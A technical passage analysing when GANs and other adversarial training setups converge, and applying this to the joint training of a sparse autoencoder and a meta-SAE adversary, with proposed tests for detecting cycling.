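Giving the discriminator more updates doesn't fix this. With $n_g$ generator updates and $n_d$ discriminator updates per round, the outcome depends on $\sqrt{n_g n_d}\;\eta f'(0)$. The players keep circling if this value is at most 2 and diverge if it is higher.

A gradient penalty does fix it. The penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ discourages a steep discriminator and changes the eigenvalues to

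$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | Circles forever |
| 0.2 | $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$ | Spirals slowly inwards |
| 1 | $-0.5$, twice | Converges fast without rotating |
| 4 | $-0.06$ and $-3.94$ | Converges slowly without rotating |

The best penalty strength is $2|f'(0)| = 1$. A stronger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets little signal. Adding Gaussian noise to the real and generated samples has a similar effect.

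Some well-known remedies fail on this example. The Wasserstein GAN replaces $f$ with $f(t) = t$ and limits how steep the discriminator can be. The best discriminator's slope then jumps from −1 to 1 as $\theta$ crosses 0, and a fixed number of gradient steps cannot reproduce this jump.

For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges if the discriminator has a gradient penalty on the real samples ($R_1$) or the generated ones ($R_2$). Training must start close enough to an equilibrium and use a small learning rate. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that $f$ curves downwards at 0, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the true distribution.

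### Where the damping comes from

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, had proved that GANs can converge locally with no penalty at all. The Dirac-GAN seems to contradict this, but the two results fit together. Nagarajan and Kolter write the Jacobian at the equilibrium, with the discriminator's weights first, as

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} 2f''(0)\,K_{DD} & f'(0)\,K_{DG} \\ -f'(0)\,K_{DG}^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

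The matrix $K_{DD}$ measures how strongly the discriminator's outputs on real data respond to its weights, and $K_{DG}$ measures how changes to the generator alter the discriminator's gradient. The lower right block is zero because at equilibrium the discriminator scores every sample as 0, so all generators have the same loss. The generator therefore has no damping of its own, and all the damping comes from the upper left block, which provides it only if $f''(0) < 0$ and $K_{DD}$ is positive.

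In the Dirac-GAN, the derivative of the discriminator's score with respect to $\psi$ is $x$, which is 0 at the only real data point. So $K_{DD} = 0$ and nothing damps the rotation. Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ raises $K_{DD}$ to $\sigma^2$, which provides damping. Nagarajan and Kolter found that Wasserstein GANs can also circle forever, but there the cause is that $f(t) = t$ has no curvature, so $f''(0) = 0$.

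Their theorem also assumes that generators near the equilibrium produce samples in exactly the same region as the real data. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption, since moving $\theta$ slightly puts every sample where there are no data. Real images probably violate it too, because they occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. Nagarajan and Kolter stress that the result is local and does not show that a suitable equilibrium exists.

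### Two learning rates

Another common remedy is to train the discriminator faster than the generator. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, reasoned that if the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay near its optimum, and the generator then trains on something close to an ordinary loss. Separate learning rates improved image quality on several datasets, and the paper proves convergence to a local equilibrium.

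The proof assumes that both learning rates shrink towards 0, with the generator's shrinking faster, but practitioners often keep them constant. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded and that gradients change smoothly, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation. The strongest assumption is that the discriminator settles at a local optimum for each fixed generator, that this optimum moves smoothly as the generator changes, and that the generator also settles when it trains against this optimum. The proof therefore assumes much of what a practitioner would want to know.

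The game $xy$ shows what separate rates can and cannot do. Let $x$ learn at rate $a$ and $y$ at rate $b$, and damp $y$ with strength $\gamma$. With very small steps, the eigenvalues solve

$$\lambda^2 + b\gamma\lambda + ab = 0$$

Without damping, the eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt{ab}$, so changing the rates only changes how fast the players circle. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $a = 1$, raising $b$ from 1 to 10 changes the eigenvalues from $-0.1 \pm 0.99i$ to $-1 \pm 3i$, and deviations shrink ten times as fast. A faster adversary can therefore strengthen existing damping but cannot create it. This fits Mescheder and colleagues' finding that two learning rates did not help on the Dirac-GAN. The Dirac-GAN also violates the assumption about the discriminator's optimum, because whenever $\theta$ is not 0, a steeper slope is always better and no best discriminator exists.

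### Discriminators that are too good

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) analyses another problem, which arises when the discriminator is close to its optimum. Real and generated images both lie on thin surfaces in a high-dimensional space. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a region of any size, so a discriminator can separate them perfectly, outputting 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones. Its output is then flat around almost all of the samples, so the generator gets no gradient to learn from.

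Arjovsky and Bottou proved how quickly the signal disappears. If the discriminator and its slope are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect ones, the generator's gradient is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. With $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gradient is at most about 0.01. The theorem requires the two surfaces not to line up perfectly and to have fewer dimensions than the space around them.

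They checked this on an image GAN after 1, 10 and 25 epochs of training by freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. Within 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude.

The 2014 convergence proof requires a fully trained discriminator, but in practice such a discriminator removes the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues knew that the loss gives little signal early in training, and suggested that the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. This keeps the gradient large, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradient grows noisier as the discriminator improves. Under a simplified model of the discriminator's errors, the updates have infinite variance. The model assumes that errors in the discriminator's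 output are unrelated to errors in its slope, which they concede is too strong.

### Mode collapse

A GAN can also settle on the wrong solution. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. This can happen when the generator trains for too long against a fixed discriminator, because the generator then does best by mapping every $z$ to whichever sample the discriminator scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and advised keeping the two networks synchronized during training.

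The loss itself can also tolerate collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou show that with the best discriminator, the $-\log D$ update follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

Both terms measure the difference between two distributions. The first, a KL divergence, is asymmetric, and this version penalises unrealistic samples far more than missing kinds of real image. If half the real images are cats and half are dogs, a generator that makes only cats has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A generator that makes 45% cats, 45% dogs and 10% meaningless images has an infinite KL divergence, because the data contain no meaningless images. The second term is symmetric, but it has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart.

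### Stable GANs in 2025 and 2026

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested how well the local theory holds in practice. They used a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one. This in effect places a boundary near every real sample, whereas the usual loss lets the generator push all its samples just past one boundary. They proved that the relativistic loss may fail to converge without a penalty, and that adding either $R_1$ or $R_2$ makes it locally convergent.

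They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset of stacked handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations.

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations generated |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 |
| Usual GAN | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |
| Usual GAN | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |

The runs with only $R_1$ diverged at every penalty strength between 0.1 and 100. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees convergence only near the equilibrium, because training starts far from it. Early in training, penalizing the discriminator's gradient on real samples does little to control it on generated samples, where it exploded. Stable training also doesn't guarantee a good generator. In the second row, training converged smoothly, but the generator missed about 30% of the combinations.

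Huang and colleagues used these results to build a simpler image generator, which beat the older StyleGAN2 on a standard set of face photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75 against 3.78 (lower is better). They turned off momentum, which averages past gradients, because it often caused failures in related GANs. Heusel and colleagues had recommended the Adam optimiser partly because this averaging might prevent mode collapse. But in a game with rotating dynamics, past gradients were computed against earlier versions of the opponent, so caution about momentum seems reasonable.

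Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* that simply enlarging a GAN made training less stable and left the generator's early layers underused. Adjusting the learning rate to the network's width and adding a training signal at intermediate layers fixed both problems. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet in 60 epochs, a quarter as many as strong competitors needed.

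Other recent methods stabilise the generator directly. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty $\alpha(\theta - \bar\theta)^2$, where $\bar\theta$ is a running average of the generator's past values. With this penalty, the Dirac-GAN converges instead of circling endlessly. A stability calculation shows that any positive $\alpha$ is enough for convergence near the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. The adversarial flow models described in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) also penalise the distance between the generator's input and its output. Many generators can produce the same distribution, and this penalty makes one of them the unique target.

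An exact analysis of a simpler case shows that training with a limited discriminator can have several stable outcomes. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) studies a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator, which can only detect differences in the overall spread of the data. If the generator assumes too little variation, the correct solution can become unstable, and new equilibria appear in which the generator only partly recovers the right directions.

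These results suggest that GANs' reputation for being untrainable is outdated. But the successful methods rely on added penalties, carefully chosen learning rates and objectives that researchers tuned for image generation.

### How hard min-max problems are in general

Results from 2026 show that no efficient algorithm can solve every smooth min-max problem. Such an algorithm would have made such tuning unnecessary. The results concern approximate stationary points, where neither player can improve by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ according to its gradient. At least one such point always exists when the objective is smooth and the domain is bounded and convex, so the only difficulty is finding one.

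*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) compares how many times an algorithm must evaluate the objective or its gradient. Each player has $d$ variables.

| Problem | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| Minimising one nonconvex function | At most about $1/\epsilon^2$ for a stationary point |
| Convex-concave game | Polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
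| Nonconvex for one player, concave for the other | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave game | Exponential in $d$ in the worst case |

The paper proves the result in the last row for players who each choose their variables freely between 0 and 1. It holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between evaluations, and even if $\epsilon$ shrinks only polynomially as $d$ grows.

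Minimisation is easier than solving a game because each small enough gradient step lowers the loss, so the process cannot return to where it started. A game generally has no single quantity that every step lowers. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that finding a stationary point of a game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but no known fast general algorithm. Earlier hardness proofs required one player's options to depend on the other's choice, which they do not in GANs.

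The hardness holds even for simple functions. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), extends it to quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms. It also holds with few variables, although that result is weaker. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, by Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), proves that with one variable per player, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ evaluations. For $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with about 20 if a method like repeated halving worked.

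These are all worst-case results about games that encode hard puzzles. They rule out a guarantee for every game but do not imply that any particular one will fail. Finding the best weights of a neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training still works well. A new adversarial method therefore needs its own evidence of convergence, either from special structure in its game or from repeated training runs.

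### Adversaries that make code units independent

GANs use an adversary to match a distribution. Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation, from the early 1990s, uses one to remove redundancy from a code. Each code unit $y_i$ outputs a number between 0 and 1. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, the predictors minimise essentially the same error that the code units maximise. With squared error and the best possible predictor, the error for unit $i$ is

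$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) - \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_i \mid \text{other units}]\big)$$

The first term rewards a unit for varying with the input, which prevents it from staying constant. The second penalises any part of that variation that can be predicted from the other units. The error is at most 0.25, which a unit reaches when it is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the rest, independently of the other units.

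Suppose the data consist of two independent fair coin flips, $A$ and $B$. The table compares three codes with two units each. The last code contains $A \oplus B$, which is 1 when the flips differ.

| Code | Prediction error per unit | Units independent? | Original flips recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $A$ | 0 | No | No |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| $A$ and $A \oplus B$ | 0.25 | Yes | Only $A$ |

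The objective rules out the redundant code, but it cannot distinguish the natural code from the mixed one. The result also depends on how powerful the predictor is. In a code with all three of $A$, $B$ and $A \oplus B$, any two units determine the third, but a linear predictor can do no better than predicting 0.5, so the redundant code would appear perfectly independent.

Schmidhuber's first experiments in 1992 used small artificial patterns. In 1996, Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin applied the method to patches of natural images, where the units learned to detect edges at particular orientations. This was encouraging for an adversarial method because many other approaches also find these features, but the networks were tiny by current standards.

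Brakel and Bengio (2017), in *Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, brought the idea closer to a GAN. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording, by looking for independent components. An encoder turns each input into a code, and a discriminator tries to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each unit's value comes from a different input in the batch. If the units are independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of codes, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. A decoder must also reconstruct the input, so the encoder cannot succeed by discarding information. The method separated both linear and nonlinear mixtures in their tests.

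FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih presented in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), applies the same shuffling to a variational autoencoder. This kind of autoencoder adds random noise to its code and penalises codes that stray from a simple reference distribution. FactorVAE adds a penalty on the total correlation, which measures how far the units are from independence:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log\frac{D(z)}{1 - D(z)}\right]$$

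Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes, and $D(z)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code is real rather than shuffled. If two units are identical coin flips, each code they produce is twice as likely under $q(z)$ as it is after shuffling. The best discriminator then outputs 2/3 for these codes, and the penalty is $\log 2$, or 0.69.

Kim and Mnih aimed for disentanglement, where each unit tracks one underlying factor such as the position, size or shape of an object. On simple synthetic images, FactorVAE had better disentanglement scores than the earlier β-VAE at similar reconstruction quality. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a stronger penalty. An adversary can therefore be useful even if its estimates are inaccurate, as long as its gradient points in roughly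 the right direction.

FactorVAE probably avoids some of the usual GAN problems for three reasons. The noise in the code makes the real and shuffled distributions overlap, so no discriminator can separate them perfectly and the vanishing-gradient theorem does not apply. The codes have only around ten dimensions, far fewer than an image. The reconstruction loss also gives the encoder a stable objective that does not depend on the adversary.

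### Why independence was not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) tested whether such methods find the true factors. The study covered more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods, including FactorVAE, on seven datasets with known factors.

They also proved that independence cannot identify the factors without further assumptions about the model and the data. The coin flips already show the problem, and it is worse for continuous codes. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, so do

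$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new unit mixes both factors equally, yet a discriminator that tests for dependence detects none. A decoder can undo the rotation, so reconstruction is just as good. Rotating by other angles gives infinitely many codes with the same loss. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density, using nonlinear mixtures where a rotation would not preserve independence.

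The experiments matched the theory. The methods generally succeeded in reducing the total correlation of the sampled codes, but the random seed and the strength of the penalty often mattered more for disentanglement than the choice of method. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without access to the true factors, and no clear evidence that disentangled codes helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples.

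The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions beyond independence, such as sparsity. If only one of two units is active at a time, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both nonzero, so a limit on active units can favour the original axes, which independence alone cannot do. But a sparser code is not always closer to the true factors, since combining "starts with S" and "short" into one latent gives a sparser code than keeping them separate.

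## Whether an autoencoder and its adversary would converge

The theory of GANs suggests that an SAE and a meta-SAE can converge if the penalty is weak compared with the reconstruction loss, or if the meta-SAE adapts quickly. But in the simplest model of the pair, training converges to the latents the SAE would have learned alone. The penalty has a lasting effect only when the meta-SAE is too small to follow every latent.

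### How the pair differs from a GAN

A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's analysis it has no damping of its own at equilibrium. An SAE also has a reconstruction loss, which gives it some damping by pulling each decoder direction back towards the data whatever the meta-SAE does.

The penalty is also bounded, and its gradient for each latent never exceeds $0.86\,\lambda_2/(n\sigma)$, no matter how the meta-SAE changes. The gradient from a discriminator has no such limit unless a gradient penalty imposes one.

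The meta-SAE's task is also simpler than a discriminator's, because it solves a regression problem on 20,480 known vectors and doesn't have to estimate a distribution from samples. Levinson treats each reconstruction as a constant, so no gradient reaches the SAE through the meta-SAE's encoder.

Training an SAE against an adversary is more like domain-adversarial training than like training a GAN. Researchers use domain-adversarial training, for example, to make a classifier that learned from labelled computer renderings work on unlabelled photographs. One network extracts features from the images. From those features, a second network classifies the images and a third tries to tell renderings from photographs. The extractor is trained to help the second network and hinder the third, so, like the SAE, it has an ordinary loss to anchor it.

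This anchor has not made training reliably stable. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, showed that when the dynamics rotate strongly, gradient descent converges near an equilibrium only if the learning rate is below a certain limit. In their tests on handwritten digits, plain gradient descent was more stable than gradient descent with momentum. Adam was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Levinson uses Adam at 0.0003, but the networks are too different to conclude that this rate is safe.

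Text classifiers have had similar problems. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to remove bias from them, describes an early attempt at adversarial training as "highly unstable and impractical".

### Two nonconvex dictionaries

The SAE and the meta-SAE are each hard to train even without the other. Tang and colleagues show that, in their approximation, an SAE's loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed. When the decoder is fixed, the loss is convex in the encoder only within regions where the same features activate the same latents. Across these regions, the loss has many partial minima, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot lower it. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so it can get stuck at similar minima.

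TopK adds jumps, because a small rotation can change which meta-latents reconstruct a decoder direction. Suppose the meta-SAE uses one meta-latent per direction and has two available, at angles of −0.2 and 0.2. The second meta-latent reconstructs a decoder direction at 0.01, so the direction moves away from it, towards 0. Once the direction passes 0, the first meta-latent reconstructs it instead, and it moves back. With steps of fixed size, it keeps jittering around 0. With eight active meta-latents, each switch should matter less, but theorems that assume smooth losses still don't apply at the jumps.

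Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so only the penalty and the term that revives them can move their decoder directions. Levinson's joint SAE had no dead latents, but the paper doesn't report how many meta-latents were dead. Any dead meta-latents would leave the adversary with fewer than its nominal 1,800. Tang and colleagues found that restarting dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. In joint training, each restart would also abruptly change the meta-SAE's training data.

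Those data change throughout training anyway. Levinson doesn't confirm that each meta-SAE update covers the whole dictionary or that the SAE trains on batches of 4,096 tokens. If both are true, the meta-SAE makes about 12,000 passes over the dictionary, six times as many as the diagnostic meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues. That would be ample for a fixed dictionary, but five updates might still be too few for the meta-SAE to adjust to the SAE's ten most recent updates.

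### One latent and one meta-latent

A model with two angles shows when the adversary keeps up. Let $u$ be the angle between a latent's decoder direction and the direction that reconstructs the data best. Let $v$ be the angle of a meta-latent that follows this latent alone. For small angles and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{a}{2}u^2 + b\,e^{-(u-v)^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = c\,(u-v)^2$$

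Here $a$ is the strength of the reconstruction loss, $b$ the strength of the penalty and $c$ the speed at which the meta-latent follows. With very small gradient steps, the angles near the rest point change at the rates

$$u' = -au + 2b(u-v), \qquad v' = 2c(u-v)$$

The only rest point is $u = v = 0$. The two eigenvalues of this system add up to $2b - a - 2c$ and multiply to $2ac$. Since the product is positive, the rest point is stable exactly when the sum is negative, which means

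$$2b < a + 2c$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the rest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $-0.7 \pm 0.71i$ | Spirals inwards |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1, twice | Moves away |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | $-0.5 \pm 1.94i$ | Spirals inwards, more slowly |

In the second case, the linear equations predict that the latent moves away forever. The full penalty is bounded, however, so its push weakens when the latent is far from the meta-latent, and the reconstruction loss pulls the latent back. Because the pair can neither settle nor move away forever, and the system has only two variables, it must cycle permanently. Reducing the learning rate would not stop the cycle, because it exists even with infinitely small steps.

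The third case has the same strong penalty but converges because the adversary is four times faster. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved a general version of this result for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A rest point is stable for every sufficiently fast adversary if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. At such a point, the adversary is at a strict local optimum, and any small move by the first player leaves that player worse off after the adversary responds. In the two-angle model, the rest point is such an equilibrium for any $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the adversary is fast enough when $c$ exceeds 1.5.

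The theorem doesn't apply directly to Levinson's method, which is not a zero-sum game. The meta-SAE minimises its average squared error, while the SAE minimises an average of exponentials. The meta-SAE can therefore lower its error on latents that have almost no penalty and neglect those with a high one. The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* also stresses that such guarantees are local, and that convergence requires a start close to the equilibrium, a suitable step size and a suitable ratio between the players' speeds.

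Even where training converges, an adversary that can follow every latent separately ends up having no effect. At the stable point $u = 0$, so the latent still points in the direction that reconstructs best, even if that direction is a compound. When the meta-latent always matches the latent, the penalty is $b$ wherever the latent points, so moving the latent does not reduce it.

### Rare latents and free rotations

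The constants $a$ and $b$ correspond to quantities in a real SAE. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, with activation $z$. Tilting its direction by a small angle $u$ adds about $f z^2 u^2$ to the average squared error, so $a = 2fz^2$ if no other latent compensates. Expanding the penalty gives $b = \lambda_2/(n\sigma^2)$. The reconstruction loss is then strong enough to hold the latent without help from a fast adversary when

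$$f z^2 > \frac{\lambda_2}{n\sigma^2}$$

At Levinson's chosen setting, a latent that fires on one token in 320 needs a squared activation above 0.0047, in the units of the training loss, to keep its decoder direction anchored. One that fires a hundredth as often needs more than 0.47. Rare latents should therefore lose their anchor first. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 1.0 multiplies each threshold by 3.3. Adam rescales the two gradients on a decoder direction roughly equally, so it should not change this comparison much, but it does change how fast the meta-SAE follows.

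Some rotations don't change the SAE's reconstruction error, such as turning all the latents that evenly cover a circle by the same angle. Here $a = 0$, and the outcome depends on whether the meta-latent moves fast enough to catch the latent. With $b = 0.3$, $c = 0.5$ and an initial gap of 0.1 between the angles, the latent moves by 0.15 and stops where the meta-latent catches it. If $b$ is larger than $c$, the meta-latent never catches up, and both keep rotating with a constant gap of $\sqrt{\ln(b/c)}$. Decoder directions could then drift throughout training while the reconstruction error stayed constant.

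### One meta-latent for two latents

Levinson's meta-SAE has far fewer meta-latents than the SAE has latents, so it cannot follow each one separately. Suppose a single meta-latent serves two latents whose best directions lie at angles $x_0$ and $-x_0$ from it. The equations become

$$u_1' = -a(u_1 - x_0) + 2b(u_1 - v), \qquad u_2' = -a(u_2 + x_0) + 2b(u_2 - v)$$

$$v' = 2c\,\big[(u_1 - v) + (u_2 - v)\big]$$

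By symmetry, the meta-latent rests halfway between the latents, at $v = 0$. Setting $u_1' = 0$ gives the latents' angles:

$$u_1 = -u_2 = \frac{a}{a - 2b}\,x_0$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, each latent settles at an angle of $1.25x_0$. The pair has converged, but the penalty has moved both latents away from the directions that reconstruct the data best. At $b = 0.3$, the angle is $2.5x_0$.

A faster adversary no longer helps, because when the latents move apart by equal amounts, their average stays fixed and so does the meta-latent. Stability therefore requires $2b < a$ for any $c$. When $2b > a$, the bounded penalty still stops the latents eventually, but far from their original angle. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.6$ and $x_0 = 0.1$, they settle at about 0.60, six times the original angle.

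This shift can be useful. If the two latents stand for "short" and "snake" and have both absorbed "starts with S", the meta-latent sits near the shared feature and pushes both latents towards what is specific to each word. But two atomic features may also lie close together, as "labrador" and "poodle" might, and the equations are the same for them. The latents become harder to reconstruct in both cases, so we can't tell from convergence whether the penalty has removed a shared part or distorted a real feature.

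### What the models leave out

Both models use small angles in a single plane and have no encoder, sampling noise or momentum. Finite steps make the conditions for convergence stricter. With simultaneous updates, the case in the table's first row converges only for learning rates below 1.4, and the case in the third only below 0.25.

A more serious omission is that a meta-latent can switch from one group of latents to another. In the cycle suggested earlier for "starts with S", the meta-SAE repeatedly drops and relearns that direction. A single angle cannot represent such a switch, so a real autoencoder and adversary could cycle even where both models are stable.

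### What the published runs suggest

In the failures at $\lambda_2 = 1.0$, both the reconstruction error and the mean $|\varphi|$ rose. The SAE and its adversary may have cycled, or the SAE may have settled on badly distorted latents. Distortion alone could explain the failures, because in the model with two latents, raising $b$ from 0.1 to 0.33 moves the latents from $1.25x_0$ to $3x_0$ without any cycling.

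The size of the error does not fit that model well, though. For a weak penalty, the shift is proportional to $b$ and the added error to $b^2$, so tripling $\lambda_2$ should increase the added error at least ninefold. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, Levinson reports that error increases by 3.5%, 9.3% and 19.6% for $\lambda_2$ of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The growth may be slower because the penalty is bounded, so it pushes little on latents that are already far from their reconstructions.

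In the same grid, the added error was largest at $\sigma^2 = 1$ for every $\lambda_2$, and about 30% to 50% smaller at 0.3 and 3. The formula for the rotating push gives a similar pattern if the adversary, the meta-SAE, reconstructed about a quarter of a typical latent's squared length. That would be well below the 55% of variance that Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE explained on GPT-2 small. Joint training may have made the dictionary harder to decompose, or the meta-SAE may have lagged behind the dictionary as it changed. The estimate is rough and relies on single runs.

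Levinson's longest run is evidence against outright divergence. After the first comparison on Gemma 2 9B, which used 75 million tokens, Levinson trained the chosen setting on 300 million more. The joint SAE then added 0.180 nats to the model's loss, compared with 0.160 for the solo SAE. A run that had diverged would probably have ended much worse, but a bounded cycle could produce the same result.

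Levinson published no training curves, meta-SAE losses or measurements of how far the decoder directions moved between checkpoints, and the paper reports no repeated joint runs with different seeds. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the selected SAE had converged or was at a favourable point in a cycle.

### How to detect a cycle

Mescheder and colleagues note that no metric reliably detects non-convergence in high-dimensional GANs. A GAN's loss curves help little, because each network's loss depends on how well the other network performs. An SAE and its meta-SAE are easier to monitor because both have reconstruction errors with a clear meaning.

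The first thing to record is the share of variance that the meta-SAE explains before and after each of its training phases. If the share rises sharply in each phase and falls again while the SAE trains, the meta-SAE is lagging behind the SAE. If the share swings slowly over many rounds, the two may be cycling. A flat curve does not rule out a cycle, because different latents can be at different stages and their swings can cancel out.

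A researcher can detect such movement by saving the dictionary at regular intervals and computing the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its earlier versions. If the directions are cycling, the similarity falls and then recovers, whereas under noise or slow drift it falls and stays low. A solo SAE with the same learning-rate schedule should serve as a control, since its directions also move.

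Another check is to compare the current meta-SAE with saved earlier versions. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) describes testing a network against earlier and later snapshots of its opponent. If an old meta-SAE reconstructs the current dictionary better than the current meta-SAE does, the SAE has probably returned to directions that the meta-SAE no longer reconstructs well.

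SAEs trained from different seeds disagree even without an adversary, so measuring agreement across seeds requires a baseline. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Matched latents from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. They also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so a comparison should cover activations as well as directions.

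Making latent directions more distinct does not always make training more repeatable. When Nelson and colleagues added a penalty that separates latents likely to be active together, the overlap in active latents fell from 63% to 53% on Pythia but rose from 52% to 59% on an image model. If joint SAEs agree less than solo SAEs, the cause could be cycling or a larger number of stable solutions. Checkpoints from a single run can help distinguish the two.

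### Testing with a fresh adversary

An adversary can fail during training even when the information it is trained to detect remains. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to detect the author's race, which the dataset inferred from dialect and location. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, about the 50% expected from guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture reached 56% when trained on the finished network's output, compared with 64.5% when the network had been trained without an adversary. Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the information about race, but much less than the original adversary's accuracy suggested.

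The new meta-SAE suggested earlier as a test of Levinson's dictionaries would serve the same purpose. Its results should be compared with the original meta-SAE's as well as across dictionaries, since a large gap between the two meta-SAEs could also mean that the original lagged behind. Several new meta-SAEs with different seeds would be better than one, since any of them could get stuck in a poor solution.

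This test is half of a measure called the duality gap, which *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) defines as

$$\mathrm{DG} = \max_{\theta_d'} F(\theta_g, \theta_d') - \min_{\theta_g'} F(\theta_g', \theta_d)$$

The generator, with parameters $\theta_g$, is trained to lower $F$, and the discriminator, with parameters $\theta_d$, is trained to raise it. The gap is the total that the players could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed fixed. It is 0 at a Nash equilibrium. The second half of the test would freeze the meta-SAE, continue training the SAE and measure how far the SAE's loss falls.

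The second half can give a false alarm. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that GANs may settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. In the third row of the table, for example, the pair is stable when both can move, but with the meta-latent frozen at 0, the latent could lower its loss from 2 to 1.19 by rotating away. A large gain against a frozen meta-SAE therefore doesn't prove that joint training is cycling.

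### Which GAN remedies carry over

Training the adversary faster should help most directly. If both networks use the same learning rate, Levinson's schedule roughly halves $c$ compared with giving each network the same number of updates. More meta-SAE updates would take little compute, since they don't require running the language model. They should reduce cycling caused by lag, but they cannot stop latents that share a meta-latent from moving away from their original directions.

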